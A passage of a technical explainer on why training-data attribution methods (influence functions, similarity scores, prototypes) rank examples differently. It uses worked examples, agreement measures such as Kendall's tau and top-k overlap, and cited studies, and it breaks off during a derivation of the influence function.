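# Why Influential-Instance and Prototype Explanations Change with the Metric or Algorithm

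## Influential instances, prototypes and how their agreement is measured

Example-based explanation is a branch of explainable machine learning that explains a model's output with a piece of data, usually an item from the training set. Other methods would give a highlighted region or a table of feature weights. Researchers have proposed many ways to pick the item, which often yield different items for the same model and output.

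Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They then scored the training images by their relevance to one test image of a 7. The inner product of the pixel values, a common similarity measure, favours the 7s that overlap most with the test image. Since no pixel value is negative, a score based on it can never count one 7 as evidence against another. Koh and Liang's own measure accounts for how the model learned, and it highlights a different 7. The model treats this image as very unlike the test image, and including it in the training set made the model less confident in the right answer. Depending on the measure, a user who asks which training images influenced the prediction may therefore get a similar image that supports it or a dissimilar one that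 worked against it.

Most readers would say these two explanations conflict. Each presents one item out of thousands as the reason for the prediction, and the picture doesn't show the calculation used to select it.

### What the example is supposed to show

An influential instance is a training example that a method scores as having most affected a given model output. The score implies that training without the example would have changed the output. A prototype is a real example chosen to represent a dataset, a class or a group of cases. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, use prototypes to help people grasp a complex data distribution, alongside "criticisms" that show what the prototypes miss. A prototype need not have changed any prediction. For example, a photograph from the middle of a dense cluster can represent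 the cluster well, but removing it would have little effect because the model would learn the same thing from its near-duplicates. An influential instance may also be unrepresentative, such as an odd, mislabelled photograph that changes a prediction.

A similar example is one that lies close to the test case on some measure. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, list similar examples as a separate format from influential instances and prototypes, but people often present them as if they were influential instances. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, give the usual wording: the model thinks this image is a cat because similar images it saw in the past were also cats. The word "because" implies that those past images influenced the prediction, but Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical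 Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, warn in a footnote that there is no guarantee that similarity reflects influence at all.

People mistake similarity for influence partly because similar examples look so convincing. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a study of image generators, compares several methods on a skateboarding picture. All of them retrieve skateboarding scenes, including general-purpose image encoders that rank by visual similarity and use no information about the generator. These are single queries, meant as illustrations, but they show that a plausible top-ranked picture is weak evidence of influence.

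### The quantities behind the scores

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $z$ for a training example and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on $z$. The gradient

$$g(z)=\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

gives the direction and rate at which that loss changes as the parameters change. The Hessian

$$H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$$

is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss over all $n$ examples. It describes curvature, that is, how steeply the loss climbs when the parameters leave their trained values in one direction or another.

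Leave-one-out influence is the most direct measure of an effect of training. Remove $z$, retrain to get new parameters $\theta_{-z}$, and compare the loss on the test case:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\theta).$$

A positive value means the model does worse without $z$, so $z$ was helping. The chapter *Influential Instances* gives an example with 222 penguins, where a classifier predicts sex from body measurements. Scoring every penguin took 222 retrainings, and removing the most influential penguin shifted the predicted probability by 1.2 percentage points on average. With 1,000 examples and a model that takes a day to train, scoring them all would take almost three years.

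The influence function avoids the retraining. It multiplies the test gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,g(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}g(z).$$

Koh and Liang derive the influence function by asking how the trained parameters would shift if the weight of the training example $z$ changed by a tiny amount. In this form, it estimates the leave-one-out value, with the same sign. For deep networks, the Hessian $H$ often can't be inverted stably, so practitioners add a constant, called damping, to its diagonal.

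A two-parameter model shows how the Hessian can change a ranking. Let the test gradient be $(1,1)$, and let the curvature be 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second. Example A has gradient $(3,0)$ and example B has gradient $(0,1)$. The dot product with the test gradient gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Weighting that product by the inverse Hessian, and leaving out the common factor $1/n$, gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 10. Both calculations are correct, but the ranking reverses because the rest of the training data constrain the first parameter tightly and the second only weakly, so B can move the model much more than A can.

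Similarity needs none of this machinery. It needs a representation $\phi(z)$, the vector that describes an input, and a way to compare two vectors, such as the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\phi(z),\phi(z'))=\frac{\phi(z)^{\top}\phi(z')}{\|\phi(z)\|\,\|\phi(z')\|}.$$

For prototypes the simplest definition is the medoid, the member of a group $C$ with the smallest total distance to the other members:

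$$m=\arg\min_{x\in C}\sum_{y\in C}d(x,y).$$

The medoid of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 is 2 if $d$ is the absolute difference and 3 if $d$ is the squared difference, because squaring gives the distant 14 more weight. Other prototype methods minimise other quantities.

### The pipeline of choices

Hanawa and colleagues use the term "relevance metric" for any function that scores how strongly a training example bears on a test case. Choosing the metric is only one of the steps in producing the explanation a user sees.

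1. The representation. An image can enter the calculation as raw pixels, as the last hidden layer of the network, as all the hidden layers together, or as the output of some other model. According to DEEL's *Prototypes*, the documentation of a software tool, raw inputs yield prototypes of the dataset, while a model's internal space yields prototypes relevant to the model.
2. The metric. Hanawa and colleagues compare 14 of them on the same classifiers: three similarity functions, each on three representations, and five scores built from gradients. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* lists heavy dependence on the distance metric among the limitations of prototypes.
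3. The behaviour. "The prediction" has to become a number before anyone can attribute it to data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, note that the loss on the test case is the common default, and they also try the raw score of one answer (the logit) and the margin by which that answer beats its rivals. Similarity scores often skip this step altogether.
4. The search algorithm. Influence methods usually score every training example and sort, though the inverse Hessian itself generally comes from an iterative approximation. Methods that choose a set work differently. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that greedy selection of a small representative set takes one of several equally important points and skips the others as redundant, whereas most influence methods give similar points similar scores.
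5. The number of examples shown, and from which end of the ranking. A list of the most influential examples may rank by absolute score, mixing help with harm, or by signed score, showing help alone. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, regard both as valid definitions of relevance.

A different decision at any of these steps can put a different example in front of the user, with the model unchanged.

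### Measuring agreement

Most comparisons start from two rankings of the same $n$ training examples for the same test case. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of examples that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on three pairs in four. Both coefficients run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and both average zero for random rankings. With 500 training examples, Spearman values for two random rankings have a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a correlation of 0.05 on one test case is little evidence of agreement.

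Users see only the top of the ranking, so the natural measure of agreement is top-$k$ overlap, the number of examples that two lists of length $k$ share, divided by $k$. Jaccard similarity divides the same number by the size of the two lists' union, so it is lower when the lists overlap only partly. For example, lists that share half their members have a Jaccard similarity of one third. Both measures average above zero even for random lists. Two random top-10% lists share 10% of their members on average, which is a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05.

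| Measure | Identical rankings | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0 |
| Top-$k$ overlap | 1 | $k/n$ (0.10 for the top 10%) |
| Jaccard similarity of top-$k$ lists | 1 | about $k/(2n-k)$ (0.05 for the top 10%) |

An overlap figure should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) measures how far one method's lists for different generated images overlap, and reports the random value, 2.0%, beside the results. One encoder reached 5.9%, which is low but about three times chance. Chance overlap is even lower for very short lists from large datasets. Two random lists of ten from 50,000 examples share 0.002 members on average, so even one shared example is far above chance, though the user still sees nine different examples in each list.

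Two rankings can have a very high overall correlation but no overlap in their top $k$. Suppose two rankings of 1,000 training examples differ only in that the examples ranked 1 to 10 in the first swap places with those ranked 11 to 20, with each group keeping its internal order. Only 100 of the 499,500 pairs change order, so Kendall's tau is 0.9996 and Spearman's rho is higher still, yet the two top-ten lists share no examples.

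That case is contrived, but ordinary noise produces a milder version of the same effect. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8 (a Spearman's rho of about 0.79), their top-10% lists share about 56% of their members and their top-1% lists only about 38%. Most of the pairs that keep the correlation high involve examples from the middle and bottom of the ranking, which nobody would display. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) warns that values of tau and top-$k$ overlap cannot be meaningfully compared, because tau is a smooth measure over the whole list and overlap has a sharp cutoff.

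*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) defines rank-biased overlap as a weighted average of the proportion of items that two rankings share at each depth $d$. The weights shrink as $p^d$, so a small $p$ concentrates the measure on the first few places. The measure has no cutoff, but its value depends on $p$, so papers that use different values of $p$ report different measures.

When two methods rank training examples by absolute score, none of these measures shows whether the methods agree on the direction of an effect. One method could list the awkward 7 from Koh and Liang's experiment as helpful and the other could list it as harmful, and the overlap would still count it as agreement. Research on feature attribution, which explains a prediction by parts of the input, includes a stricter measure. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), "sign agreement" counts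 a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both lists. The same rule can be applied directly to training examples.

Averaging over test cases can also hide large differences between them. Schoenegger and Roth argue that correlation over the full ranking gives an incomplete view, and they add a test of pairwise prediction. For each test case, they fit a logistic regression that predicts which of two training documents method B ranks higher from the difference between method A's scores for them. Some pairs of methods reached high accuracy with negligible average correlation. They interpret this as a sign that methods can agree on relative importance without agreeing on the full ranking. But Kendall's tau already measures agreement over pairs. With one variable and no intercept, the regression can do little except follow A's order or reverse it, so an accuracy of 0.75 on a test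 case corresponds to a tau near 0.5 or near −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests instead that the two methods rank documents alike on some test cases and in reverse on others.

### Four comparisons that look alike

The same coefficient can describe quite different experiments, and "the explanations disagree" may refer to any of them.

The opening example compares two methods while keeping the model and data fixed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues made this comparison with BERT, a language model, and found only a modest correlation between similarity-based and gradient-based rankings.

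The same study also computed the influence function for BERT twice, once over the top five layers and once over the last layer alone, because using all the parameters takes too much computation. The two rankings correlated highly. If they had correlated poorly, identifying an explanation would have required naming the layers used as well as the method.

When one method is applied to two training runs, the model itself changes. A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that an example's influence may vary substantially between retrainings, and they describe an "expected influence" that averages over runs. Even an exact method can give different results for two runs, since the two models may have relied on different examples.

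Finally, one can run the same method on two samples of data. An example's influence depends on what else is in the training set, because other examples may duplicate or contradict it. Prototypes depend on the sample even more directly. Adding 15 and 16 to the five numbers above moves the medoid under absolute difference from 2 to 3, even though the metric and algorithm stay the same.

Experiments can easily confuse disagreement caused by the explanation method with disagreement caused by training. Suppose two teams each train a copy of the same network, apply different methods, and find a rank correlation of 0.6 between their results. If either method's results would also correlate at only 0.6 between the two copies, the figure is no evidence that the methods differ. To attribute the disagreement to the method, the teams would have to run both methods on one copy, then repeat each method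 on the other to measure how much of the gap comes from training alone.

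## The view that different metrics answer different questions

When two methods rank the training examples of one trained model differently, both may be accurate but measure different things, in which case exact computation would not remove the disagreement. In linear regression, for example, statisticians can compute exactly what happens when they remove a data point, but they still have to decide what counts as a large effect.

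### The choice of norm in linear regression

A linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, and the weights are its coefficients. Removing case $i$ and refitting moves the coefficients from $\hat\beta$ to $\hat\beta_{(i)}$, and a short formula gives the new values without any refitting. This movement is a vector with one entry per coefficient, so an analyst who wants to rank cases has to turn it into a single number. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, did so with a norm:

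$$D_i(M,c)=\frac{(\hat\beta_{(i)}-\hat\beta)^{\top}M\,(\hat\beta_{(i)}-\hat\beta)}{c}.$$

The analyst chooses the matrix $M$, which sets how much movement in each direction counts. The constant $c$ is the same for every case, so it doesn't affect their order. If $M$ is the identity matrix, the numerator is the squared distance that the coefficients move. If $M=X^\top X$, where $X$ is the table of predictor values, the numerator is the total squared change in the model's fitted values. The second choice, suitably scaled, gives Cook's distance, which most statistical packages report.

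Suppose $X^\top X$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Removing case U changes the coefficients by (0.2, 0), and removing case V changes them by (0, 1). Each case's score is the squared size of its change, weighted by a chosen matrix. With the identity matrix, which measures movement in the coefficients, U scores 0.04 and V scores 1. With $X^\top X$, which measures movement in the fitted values, U scores 4 and V still scores 1. The scores are all exact, so the change in ranking is not due to approximation error.

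An analyst who cares about a single prediction at predictor values $x_0$ can set $M=x_0x_0^\top$, which gives the squared change in that prediction. V then has the larger effect at $x_0=(1,1)$, and U has the larger effect at $x_0=(10,1)$.

But some choices of $M$ are worse than others. If the analyst records the first predictor in centimetres instead of millimetres, its coefficient becomes ten times as large. Under the identity matrix, U's movement grows from 0.2 to 2 and U now ranks above V, although the underlying data and the predictions have not changed. The scores under $X^\top X$ stay the same.

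Cook (1986) later criticised building diagnostics from the influence curve, the theoretical function behind these measures. An analyst must pick one of the curve's many sample versions and then a norm, and Cook thought that even in ordinary linear regression this obscured the problem more than it illuminated it. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of measures, worked out how they were related, and concluded that three of them plus some graphs were enough. So there may be far fewer distinct questions than named measures.

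### Three similarity measures, three nearest examples

Similarity measures can also disagree without any error. Take a test vector (2, 2) and three training vectors.

| Training vector | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1.5) | 0.50 | 7 | 0.990 |
| B = (6, 3) | 4.12 | 18 | 0.949 |
| C = (1, 1) | 1.41 | 4 | 1.000 |

A is the closest by Euclidean distance, B has the largest dot product and C has the largest cosine. Expanding the squared distance between the test vector $t$ and a training vector $v$ shows where the difference comes from:

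$$-\|t-v\|^2=2\,t^\top v-\|v\|^2-\|t\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every training vector, so ranking by Euclidean distance is equivalent to ranking by the dot product minus a penalty for length. The cosine divides the dot product by length instead. If all the training vectors had the same length, the three rankings would be identical.

Whether length should count depends on what it represents. Suppose the two numbers are a document's word counts on two topics, in hundreds, and the test document has 200 words on each. Someone looking for a near-duplicate wants A, which has 200 and 150. Someone looking for the same balance of topics wants C, which has 100 on each, and someone looking for as much material as possible on the two topics wants B. Each of them needs a different measure, and calculating the other two more precisely would not help.

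### One update or a full refit

The same reasoning applies when the inverse Hessian reverses a ranking based on gradients. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1), training examples P and Q have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. P ranks first by dot product, with a score of 3 against 2 for Q, but Q ranks first by influence function, with a score of 2 against 0.75 for P.

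The dot product and the influence function can both be exact, so the dot product is more than a crude version of the influence function with the Hessian left out to save time. Both are exact when the model is at the minimum of a quadratic training loss with this Hessian and the losses on P, Q and the test case are linear in the parameters. If we then add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to either P or Q and run gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the test loss falls by the following amounts, in units of $\varepsilon$.

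| Steps of gradient descent | Extra weight on P | Extra weight on Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Until it settles | 0.75 | 2.00 |

P has the larger gradient and the larger effect at first, but the higher curvature along the first parameter soon makes its effect level off, and Q's effect becomes larger at the fourth step. The dot product is the right score for the effect of one more update, and the influence function for the effect once the model has settled. Asking which example "influenced" the prediction could refer to either effect.

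### What normalisation does to large gradients

In a two-class logistic regression, an example's gradient is its input multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label. The gap is 0.01 for an example whose label the model gives a probability of 0.99, and 0.9 for a mislabelled example whose label it gives a probability of 0.1. If the two inputs have the same length, the mislabelled example's gradient is 90 times as large. The dot product and the influence function scale with this gradient, so the example's score is also multiplied by 90 for every test case. A few odd examples can therefore top the lists for many unrelated predictions.

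*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used influence functions to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without repeats, the lists would have included 50,000 training images, but they included 4,869. The model gave the labels of those images an average probability of only 0.511.

Their remedy is to divide an example's influence by how much it moves the model as a whole. They derive this from a constrained question: if the model may change only by a small fixed amount, which training example should one reweight to change the test loss most? The answer depends on how one measures the change in the model. If one measures it by the distance the parameters move, the score for training example $i$ is

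$$\frac{|g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i|}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}.$$

If one measures it by the expected squared change in the loss, the score is

$$\frac{|g_{\text{test}}^\top F^{-1}g_i|}{\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i}},$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which can replace the Hessian in models trained by maximum likelihood. This is the choice of norm from regression again. The distance version uses the identity matrix as $M$. The loss version uses $F$, which in linear regression is proportional to $X^\top X$.

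The two versions can also give different results. For P and Q above, the distance version scores both 1. The loss version, with the Hessian in place of $F$, scores P 0.5 and Q 1. This Hessian version is the "relative influence" that Hanawa and colleagues compare with other metrics. They also test the plain cosine between gradients, which ignores curvature and scores both P and Q 0.71.

With normalisation, the top-five lists on CIFAR-10 covered 26,430 images on average, and the average probability of their labels rose to 0.928. Barshan and colleagues also retrained a logistic regression on handwritten digits without the top example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples picked by influence functions moved the parameters by 0.039 on average, and removing those picked by the normalised score moved them about a tenth as much. The constraint should produce this difference, so the result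 confirms that the method works as designed, but not that the normalised examples are better explanations.

Normalisation also has a drawback. A training image that the model already fits almost perfectly has a tiny gradient and barely affects the model, yet it can rank first on a normalised list if its gradient points in the right direction. A user would be wrong to assume that removing this image would change the prediction most. Barshan and colleagues accept that high-loss outliers may be just what a developer wants when debugging a model, and they recommend the normalised score for explaining predictions to end users.

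### Rescaling that changes similarity but not the model

In these examples, someone could sensibly want each of the competing answers. This is harder to argue when the measure depends on a feature of the representation that training did not determine.

Some recommender systems learn a vector for every user and every item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose such a system has items Q = (2, 1), R = (1, 0) and S = (0, 1). Q's cosine is 0.89 with R and 0.45 with S, so Q is more similar to R. If we multiply the second coordinate of every item by 4 and divide the second coordinate of every user by 4, every dot product between a user and an item stays the same, and so do the recommendations. But Q is now (2, 4) and S is (0, 4), so Q's cosine is 0.45 with R and 0.89 with S, which makes Q more similar to S.

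Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that a common way of training such models leaves this scaling free. The model approximates a table $X$ of users and items by $XAB^\top$, where the rows of $B$ are the item vectors and the rows of $XA$ are the user vectors. If the training objective penalises only the size of the product $AB^\top$, then for any invertible diagonal matrix $D$ the matrices $AD$ and $BD^{-1}$ are an equally good solution, because

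$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top=AB^\top.$$

The cosines between items depend on the scaling $D$. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Another choice gives ordinary graded similarities. In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50-dimensional vectors, three moderate choices of $D$ gave very different patterns of similarity.

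Training that penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, much as weight decay does in a neural network, removes the freedom. The solution is then unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting similarities are the best ones. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may be regularised differently, with different effects on scale. Their remedies include training with the cosine from the start and comparing items in the original data space. For text, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether an encoder's geometry makes cosine similarity reliable.

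The gradient dot product has a related weakness. If we describe the same model with a new first parameter that is twice the old one, every gradient halves in that direction, so P's dot product with the test gradient falls from 3 to 0.75 while Q's remains 2. The influence function gives 0.75 and 2 in both descriptions, because the Hessian changes along with the gradients. A defender of the dot product can reply that gradient descent also takes a different path in the new coordinates, so the score correctly reflects a step in the coordinates the engineers used. That reply doesn't work for a cosine whose scale the training objective didn't fix. When two rankings differ only in that scale, it's hard to find a question about the model that would favour either.

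### Behaviour, intervention and training process

Li and colleagues give the view a general form. They define an influence question by a specification with three parts: the behaviour $B$ that one measures, the intervention, which is the change one makes to the data, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. The influence of training example $k$ on a test case $q$ is then

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}})-B(q;\theta)\right],$$

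where $\theta$ are the parameters of the actual model and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ are those of the counterfactual model, the one that would result from the change. The expectation averages over any randomness in training.

Most practical scores approximate this quantity near the actual model, and the approximation has a common structure. Start with the simplest process, a single gradient step of size $\eta$ on example $k$:

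$$\theta_k^{\text{cf}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z_k,\theta).$$

For a small step, the change in behaviour is approximately the behaviour's gradient times the change in parameters:

$$B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}})-B(q;\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta B(q;\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z_k,\theta).$$

The parameters affect both the behaviour and the loss only through the model's outputs, which in a classifier are one raw score, or logit, per class. Write $J_q$ and $J_k$ for the matrices of derivatives of the outputs on $q$ and $k$ with respect to the parameters. Write $s_B$ for the derivative of the behaviour with respect to the outputs on $q$, and $s_L$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs on $k$. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta B=J_q^\top s_B$ and $\nabla_\theta L=J_k^\top s_L$. Other training processes replace the step size $\eta$ with a matrix $R$ that describes how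 the parameters respond to a small push. Substituting gives

$$\hat I(q,k)=-\,s_B^\top\,\left(J_q\,R\,J_k^\top\right)\,s_L.$$

The behaviour signal $s_B$ selects which outputs on the test case matter. The training signal $s_L$ gives the direction and strength of the change that training on $k$ makes to its own outputs. For the usual classification loss, $s_L$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label, so it is close to zero for a well-fitted example and large for a mislabelled one. The interaction matrix in the middle describes how much changing the outputs on $k$ also changes the outputs on $q$. For one gradient step, $R$ is $\eta$ times the identity matrix. For a full local refit, it is $H^{-1}$, which recovers the influence function.

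The familiar methods differ in what they put in each place.

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the data | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output of a linear layer on fixed features | Add a term that rewards a higher output on $k$ | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the test case | Give $k$ more weight | One gradient step |
| TracIn | Loss on the test case | Give $k$ more weight | Steps added up over training |
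| Influence function | Loss on the test case | Give $k$ infinitesimally more weight | Local refit |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour on the test case | Remove $k$ | Retraining |

TracIn adds up gradient dot products, weighted by the learning rate, at checkpoints saved during training. Leave-one-out makes a finite change, so the formula only approximates it. Getting the exact value requires adding up the local effects along a path from the original model to the retrained one.

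Feature similarity needs the most contrived specification. Take a linear layer with output $w^\top\phi(x)$ on fixed features $\phi$. Add a loss of $-w^\top\phi(x_k)$, which falls as the output on example $k$ rises, and take one gradient step. The weights move by $\eta\,\phi(x_k)$, and the output on the test case changes by exactly

$$\eta\,\phi(q)^\top\phi(x_k).$$

This is the dot product of the features multiplied by a constant. It contains neither the label of $k$ nor the model's error on $k$. In the decomposition, feature similarity keeps the interaction and drops both signals.

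### Exact rankings that still disagree

The decomposition explains why rankings could differ, but not whether they differ much. To find out, Li and colleagues used a model for which they could compute the counterfactual quantities accurately, logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. With a penalty on large weights, the model's training loss has a single minimum, which they located very precisely. Each run had 20,000 training examples, and they ranked 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 test cases. They changed one part of the specification at a time and averaged Kendall's tau over test cases and three seeds. To check a model without a single minimum, they repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

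| Part changed | Comparison | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
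| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The perfect agreement in the first row follows from algebra. The soft margin compares the logit of the correct class with a smooth combination of the other classes' logits. It equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and the loss is $-\log p$. Any change that lowers the loss therefore raises the soft margin, and ranking changes by either measure gives the same order. Li and colleagues prove this for any two behaviours related by a strictly increasing function. Their proof treats each counterfactual model as one fixed set of parameters. If training is random and one averages over runs, the order can change, because applying a curved function before averaging gives a different result from applying it afterwards.

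The hard margin subtracts only the strongest rival's logit from the correct one, while the logit alone ignores the rivals. A training example that raises the correct logit by 1 and the strongest rival's by 2 is therefore helpful under the logit but harmful under the hard margin. Such reversals were common. On FashionMNIST, the loss and the logit agreed on whether an example helped or harmed in only 57% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A developer who switched from one to the other, perhaps only because it is easier to compute, would change the helpful or harmful label on 43% of training examples.

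Changing the training process had the largest effect. A tau of 0.043 means that the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings put about 52% of pairs in the same order. The Hessian was damped, but damping moves the inverse-Hessian ranking towards that of the dot product, so it is unlikely to have caused the disagreement. Five steps gave almost the same ranking as one, which fits the toy example above, where the order reversed only after several steps.

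The one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings on FashionMNIST shared 38% of the examples in their top 5%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Users who saw only the highest-ranked examples would see more agreement than the tau suggests, though most of the examples would still differ.

How much the choice of intervention changes the ranking depends on the size of the extra weight. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 examples, as is usual, each example has a weight of 0.00005. Adding a weight of 0.1 is then like adding 2,000 copies of one picture, so it's not surprising that the ranking differs from the one for removing a single copy. With an extra weight of 0.00001, a fifth of a copy, tau was 0.980. So for this model, the choice between removing an example and slightly upweighting it barely affects the order.

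On CIFAR-10 the intervention results look quite different, although Li and colleagues describe the patterns as qualitatively the same. Removal and upweighting were nearly uncorrelated at both weights in the table, and they agreed on the sign of an effect for only 5% and 11% of candidates, whereas two unrelated sets of scores would agree on about half. A likely explanation is that the network had not reached a minimum when training stopped, so restarting the optimiser would shift the predictions in much the same way whichever example was removed or upweighted. Comparing removal with upweighting requires flipping the sign of the removal scores, so a shared shift would appear as opposite signs almost everywhere. If so, these two figures reflect a poor reference calculation and are weak evidence that removal and upweighting are different questions. The FashionMNIST results don't have this problem,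 and they are enough to show that exact rankings can disagree.

### Whether any method can be wrong

If every method defines its own question, it may seem that no method can be wrong, because a developer could always explain strange results by saying that the method measured something else.

Li and colleagues answer that error is well defined once the specification is fixed, as the gap between a method's estimate and the exact value for that specification. If two methods with the same specification disagree, at least one is wrong, although the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Li and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST by comparing approximate scores with exact references for the same question. As the size of a single gradient step grew from 0.01 to 1, the approximate ranking of effects on the loss or the hard margin became less accurate. The ranking of effects on the logit stayed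 accurate because the logit in logistic regression is linear in the parameters, so the approximation is exact. The inverse-Hessian ranking also moved further from the ranking after an actual refit as the extra weight increased.

This reply works for influence functions, which estimate a quantity that was defined beforehand. It works less well for feature similarity, whose specification was constructed to fit the score. The same construction works for any kernel, since a kernel is by definition a dot product in some feature space. It even covers Euclidean distance. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|t-v\|^2)$ ranks examples in the same order as distance does, so that order is also an exact influence ranking for some linear layer and some single gradient step. Almost any similarity score is therefore free of error if its specification may be chosen after the method.

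The question therefore has to come from the person who wants the explanation. Someone who asks whether the model would still have called a picture a cat without a certain training photograph has already fixed most of the specification: the behaviour is the predicted class, the intervention is removal and the process is retraining. A method can then fail because it estimates the right quantity poorly, or because it accurately estimates a different one. Li and colleagues found that the second kind of failure matters in practice, since the choice of behaviour changed which corrupted examples a method detected in both image classifiers and language models. Feature similarity may be exact for the linear layer they constructed, but that isn't evidence of what the classifier would have predicted without the photograph.

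## The view that a correct ranking exists and approximation hides it

Much of the work on influence methods starts from the idea that training examples have a correct ranking. On this view, there is a definite answer to what the model would have predicted without a certain photograph in its training data. Leave-one-out retraining for every training example would give the true ranking, and any method that ranked the examples differently would be wrong. Methods disagree because retraining for every example takes too much computation, so each method estimates the result and does so badly. If that is right, the methods' lists of top examples should grow more alike as the estimates improve.

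### Deriving the influence function

The influence function is the best-known estimate, and Koh and Liang derived it for modern models under assumptions that neural networks often break. The first is that the average training loss, $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$, is strongly convex. This means that it is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that its Hessian $H$ has an inverse. The second is that training reached the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R$, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$.

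Now give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$. At the new minimum the gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

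Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, shows how fast the parameters move:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+g(z)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}g(z).$$

By the chain rule, the test loss changes at the rate $-g(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}g(z)$. The third assumption is that removing one example is a small enough change that this rate stays constant from $\varepsilon=0$ to $\varepsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the rate by $-1/n$ gives the influence function, $\frac{1}{n}\,g(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}g(z)$, which estimates the leave-one-out effect.

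The third assumption can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss on $z$ is $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, so training on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 gives their mean, 4. Removing 14 moves the mean to 1.5, a shift of −2.5, but the same reasoning predicts a shift of −2. The predicted shift is a fifth too small whichever of the five numbers is removed, so their ranking is still correct.

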